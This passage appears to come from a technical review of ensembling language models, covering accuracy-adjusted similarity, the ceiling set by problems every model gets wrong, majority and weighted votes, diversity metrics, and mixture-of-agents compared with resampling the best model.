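However, this measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, which happens less with accurate models. The questions that strong models still miss may also be unusual, with an especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right, and that better models may be more likely to choose them.

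Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. They calculate the chance that two models give the same answer, right or wrong, if each picks an option according to the probabilities it assigns. They compare this with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

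similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 70 percent of four-option questions and put all their probability on one option. If they were independent, both would be right on 49 percent of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3 percent, so they would be expected to agree on 52 percent. If they agree on 76 percent, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A similarity of zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

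Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and also within individual subjects. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that question difficulty explains the trend.

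### The all-wrong ceiling

No vote can find the right answer to a question that every member gets wrong. The same is true of a router, which sends each question to one model, and of a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and a stronger one if the cheap one seems unsure. Any method that outputs one of its members' answers obeys two limits:

accuracy ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate

gain over the best member ≤ best member's error rate − all-wrong rate

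Choosing among models' answers cannot help on a problem that every model gets wrong, a limit that earlier research on classifiers had already described. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this limit for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, the best model was right 83.6 percent of the time. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent (95 percent interval: 3.0 to 8.1). Picking a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would therefore have scored 94.8 percent, 11.2 percentage points above the best model.

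Chen also tested whether this all-wrong rate could have been predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden score on each problem and fails when the score is too low. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations that match the pairwise failure rates. The predicted rate is 2.1 percent with one correlation for all pairs and 2.3 percent with a separate correlation for each pair. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the 2.1 percent prediction (90 percent interval: 1.7 to 3.4).

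In random subsets of the pool, the gap between prediction and observation grew with the number of models. A small set of problems that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. If 5 percent of problems are of this kind, the all-wrong rate can't fall below 5 percent no matter how many models the pool contains, but the bell-curve prediction keeps falling toward zero.

Pairwise overlap can't determine the all-wrong rate even in principle, as trios A and B showed earlier. Chen gives a more extreme example, with three models that are each wrong half the time and pairs that are wrong together a quarter of the time. Two very different arrangements fit this description:

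| Share of questions | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 0.25 | 0 |
| One model wrong | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two models wrong | 0.75 | 0 |
| Three models wrong | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling on accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote right | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The vote is far less accurate in the arrangement with the higher ceiling. A high ceiling means that at least one member is usually right, but the vote is still wrong if the other members outvote it.

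Lucky guesses alone can make the ceiling high on multiple-choice tests. If 20 models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 99.7 percent of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models answered the same questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. The smaller pool probably explains part of this difference, because 18 models are more likely than 52 to all fail on the same question.

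Routers didn't come close to perfect selection either. On an easier mix of tests with 15 models, the best model scored 92.3 percent and perfect selection would have scored 96.7 percent. Chen tried four routers. One captured about 9 percent of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero, and two did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, received a description of each model's strengths and chose the model with the best overall score for every question.

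### How often do three models beat the best one?

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* tested every trio of models within each of three pools. The first is the MMLU-Pro pool described earlier. The second answered TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, and the third answered MuSiQue, which asks for short written answers that combine facts from several paragraphs.

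| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Trios | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Trios that beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Same, with the best member chosen on separate questions | 16.15% | 12.81% | 3.42% |
| Mean gain over the best member, in points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |
| Questions where the vote corrects the best member | 2.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
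| Questions where the vote wrongly overrules it | 5.9% | 3.9% | 9.5% |

The last two rows follow from the mean gain and the ratio of harmful to helpful changes, which was 2.7, 3.3 and 3.9 on the three tests.

In every trio, the best model missed at least one question that another member got right, but the vote corrects the best model only when both of the others are right. Much more often, both of the others were wrong on a question the best model got right. No four-model vote beat its best member, partly because a two-to-two split counted as wrong.

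Chen found a similar pattern in all 455 trios drawn from 15 models. On average, the vote was less accurate than the trio's best model by about 10 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 points on the easier mix of tests.

These results depend heavily on the pools. The MMLU-Pro models ranged from about 49 to 85 percent accuracy, and the count includes every trio that combines one strong model with two weak ones. The figures describe how a trio drawn at random would do, and choosing members carefully could give better results.

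How the votes are scored matters less. On MuSiQue, a vote counted as right if two of the three members were right, even if they worded the answer differently. A vote on the wording, which is closer to practical use, beat the best member in only 3 of 1,140 trios. The TruthfulQA results come from a November 2026 revision, which replaced earlier data in which the right option always came first. When the revision used only the 19 models common to all three pools, the success rates were nearly the same.

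### What diversity adds once accuracy is known

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* also tested whether five measures of diversity could explain which trios gained most. Three of them need a short definition:

- Strict diversity is the share of inputs on which two members are not both right, averaged over pairs.
- Jaccard similarity is the number of errors two members share, divided by the number of inputs on which at least one of them errs.
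- Focal diversity is the generalized diversity defined earlier, calculated only on inputs that one chosen member gets wrong and then averaged over members.

The other two are disagreement, counting only whether each answer is right or wrong, and double fault.

Strict diversity turned out to be almost another name for low accuracy. Its rank correlation with one minus the members' mean accuracy was 0.99 on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA and 0.97 on MuSiQue. This is partly a matter of arithmetic:

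strict diversity = 2 × (1 − mean accuracy) − double fault

Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy have a strict diversity of 0.19, and two with 60 percent accuracy have 0.64. Choosing models for high strict diversity would therefore mostly mean choosing weak ones.

The table shows how each measure correlates with the vote's gain over its best member. The first number in each cell is the raw correlation, and the second adjusts for the best member's accuracy and the mean accuracy.

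| Measure | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.68, then 0.32 | −0.57, then 0.24 | −0.43, then 0.01 |
| Disagreement | −0.69, then 0.29 | −0.62, then 0.25 | −0.59, then −0.13 |
| Double fault | −0.48, then −0.40 | −0.30, then −0.52 | −0.18, then −0.18 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.52, then −0.21 | 0.54, then −0.18 | 0.52, then 0.16 |
| Focal diversity | −0.49, then 0.11 | −0.50, then 0.09 | −0.60, then −0.34 |

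Before adjusting for accuracy, diversity correlates with worse voting results, and shared errors correlate with better ones. Adjusting for accuracy reverses nearly all of these signs on the two multiple-choice tests. On MuSiQue, most of the adjusted correlations are weak, and the one for focal diversity stays negative.

The correlation for double fault keeps the expected sign everywhere, but it weakens when the adjustment includes the accuracy of all three members. It shrinks to −0.20 on TruthfulQA and −0.07 on MuSiQue, a proportionally larger drop than on MMLU-Pro. The MuSiQue figure could easily be zero, and the TruthfulQA figure is sensitive to how the study extracts answers from the models' text. The formula for a vote of three also produces some negative correlation by itself, as explained earlier.

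Once the members' accuracies were known, the five diversity measures barely helped predict the gain from voting on new questions. The accuracies of the three members, measured on half the questions, explained 60 percent of the variation in gain on the other half for MMLU-Pro, 51 percent for TruthfulQA and 65 percent for MuSiQue. Adding any of the diversity measures raised these figures by at most 0.1 percentage points and usually lowered them slightly.

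Accuracy largely determines which trios gain because it varies so much within these pools. Overlapping errors may still do harm despite this result. If all the models were equally accurate, any difference in gain would have to come from how their errors overlap.

### Weighted votes between two models

As shown earlier, a two-model vote that settles disagreements by coin toss can't beat its better member. A weighted vote can beat it if each model answers each question many times, because the repeated answers show how consistent each model is. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) had ten open-weight models answer every question 24 times. For each of the 45 pairs, Ali gave the stronger model 60 percent of the voting weight and the weaker one 40 percent.

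Suppose the stronger model gives the right answer 11 times and one wrong answer 13 times, so a vote of its answers alone would be wrong. The weaker model gives the right answer 20 times and the same wrong answer 4 times. If each of the weaker model's answers counts two thirds as much as each of the stronger model's, the right answer wins the combined vote by about 24 to 16.

Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker of the two models gets right. The share that only the stronger model gets right is r plus the difference between their accuracies. So unless the models are equally accurate, there are more questions on which voting could overturn the stronger model's right answer than questions on which it could correct a wrong one.

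On SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, the vote fixed an average of 34 percent of the questions that only the weaker model got right. It lost 17 percent of those that only the stronger model got right. Using Ali's more precise rates, and ignoring the small changes on other questions, we get:

gain ≈ 0.338 × r − 0.165 × (r + gap)

Adding the weaker model can help only if its accuracy is less than about 1.05 × r below the stronger model's, where r is the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right. For example, if r is 6 percent, the weaker model can help only if it is less than about 6 points behind.

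Ali tested this formula on two other data sets without changing the two rates. One was GPQA Diamond, and the other was a set of digital forensics tasks in which the models used software tools to investigate disk images and network traffic. The table shows how many pairs gained and how much of the variation in gain each quantity explained.

| | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
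| Questions | 3,000 | 198 | 98 |
| Pairs that gained | 20 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Explained by correlation of errors | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Explained by adjusted correlation | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Explained by accuracy gap | 56% | 18% | 68% |
| Explained by the formula | 71% | 28% | 73% |

The adjusted correlation is the ordinary correlation divided by the highest value possible given the two models' accuracies. Subtracting it from one gives the ratio of r to the value r would have if the models' errors were independent. On SuperGPQA, this ratio ranged from 0.22 to 0.52, so weaker models correctly answered far fewer of the questions that stronger models missed than independent errors would imply.

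The ordinary correlation was nearly useless. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* likewise reports that raw dependence is a poor guide when accuracies differ. The adjusted correlation worked well only on SuperGPQA. The formula was the most reliable across the data sets because it also includes the accuracy gap.

Even the formula has limited practical value, because it requires labeled answers from both models. With just two answers from each model to each question, calculating the vote directly ranked the pairs more accurately than the formula did (rank correlation 0.90 versus 0.73). The formula is mainly useful when each model has answered only once.

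Ali's baseline is also stricter than a single answer, because the combined vote must beat the stronger model's vote over its own 24 answers. The two best models on SuperGPQA passed this test. Their individual accuracies were 69.0 and 67.9 percent, and their combined vote with equal weights reached 70.8 percent.

### Mixing models or asking the best one again

Six answers can come from six different models or all from the best one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) favored using different models. In its method, several models write answers, and another model, the aggregator, reads them and writes a new one. The aggregator can write an answer that no member gave, so the method can be right even when every member is wrong. Using only open models, the method scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions,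 compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4 Omni.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the experiment with six open models, then kept the same aggregator and replaced the six models' answers with six from the best model, WizardLM-2-8x22B. Combining answers from the six models scored 59.1 percent, while combining six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7 percent. WizardLM alone scored 53.1 percent, and the weakest model scored 25.4 percent.

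The mixture beat its best member by 6 points, so it passes Dietterich's test. It was still the worse choice, because querying the best member six times gained twice as much.

Li and colleagues also tried three smaller models, each specialized in one area. They tested 13 mixtures on general knowledge (MMLU), code understanding (CRUX) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows accuracy in percent.

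| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Best model resampled, general model as aggregator | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Best model resampled, same model as aggregator | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Resampling the best model did better than every mixture on each test. But the mixtures' poor results on code and mathematics may come partly from the aggregator rather than from mixing. On MATH, when the general model aggregated the specialist's answers, the result was less accurate than a single answer from the specialist.

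Across about 70 combinations of models and sampling settings, both the quality and the variety of the proposed answers helped. Final accuracy was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher, depending on the test, when the answers' average accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and 1.4 to 2.8 points higher when their variety was. More variety was therefore useful at the same quality, but mixing in weaker models usually lowered quality too much for the added variety to make up for it.

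Chen compared mixing different models with resampling the best one, using models closer in quality and a vote instead of an aggregator. The six models had MMLU-Pro accuracies between 74 and 86.5 percent. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between different models, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. With three answers per vote, the mixed ensembles were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate.

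The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across the 60 ways that Chen divided the sampled answers. These results reuse the same models and questions, so they are not independent. A different way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that could be due to chance. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. Chen considers the benefit supported in only one setting.

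### Forecasts and deliberately different errors

The clearest case for mixing language models is the forecasting experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, in which the best team of five forecasts came from four models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made very similar forecasts, and mixing them gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the fine-tuned model to them gained about 2.7 points.

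They also report that the best team never took all five forecasts from one model, but their rules guaranteed this by allowing at most three from any model. A separate test provides better evidence because it allowed any weighting of three models, including all the weight on one. The best mixture gave the fine-tuned model 56 percent of the weight, Gemini 3 Pro 26 percent and GPT-5 18 percent.

All of these studies combine models without changing them. D-FUSEr, a 2026 method by Baek and colleagues, instead changes the pattern of errors in language models' reasoning. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* cites it as evidence that such changes can improve a majority vote. As with image networks trained to disagree, the experiment still has to separate the effect of different errors from that of any change in accuracy.

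### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between these studies' results comes from how close the members are in accuracy. Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, then added a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen, raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding a coding model that was 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points. In Ali's forensics test, the two best models scored 31.1 and 22.4 percent. The weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on only 2.6 percent of questions, far less than the 8.7-point gap between them, and the weighted vote did worse than the stronger model. By contrast, the forecasters in Aitchison and colleagues' study scored within a few points of one another.

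Combining models of similar accuracy doesn't always help. On GPQA Diamond, Ali's two best models were only 2 points apart, but giving the weaker one any weight made the vote less accurate. The test has only 198 questions, however, so a single question changes the result by half a point. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, six answers from Llama alone scored 71.3 percent on MMLU, slightly better than a mixture of Llama and Qwen, which scored 70.7 percent.

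The rule for combining answers also matters, as it did for pairs of image classifiers. Ali's repeated answers and Aitchison and colleagues' averaged probabilities both give more influence to a model that strongly favors one answer. The simple votes in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* don't account for each model's confidence.

The task also determines what counts as a gain. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. Averaging them to 0.75 changes the forecasting score but not the yes-or-no prediction, so a mixture can score better without getting any more questions right. A mathematics test is scored only on whether answers are right, so a vote can gain there only by replacing wrong answers with right ones.
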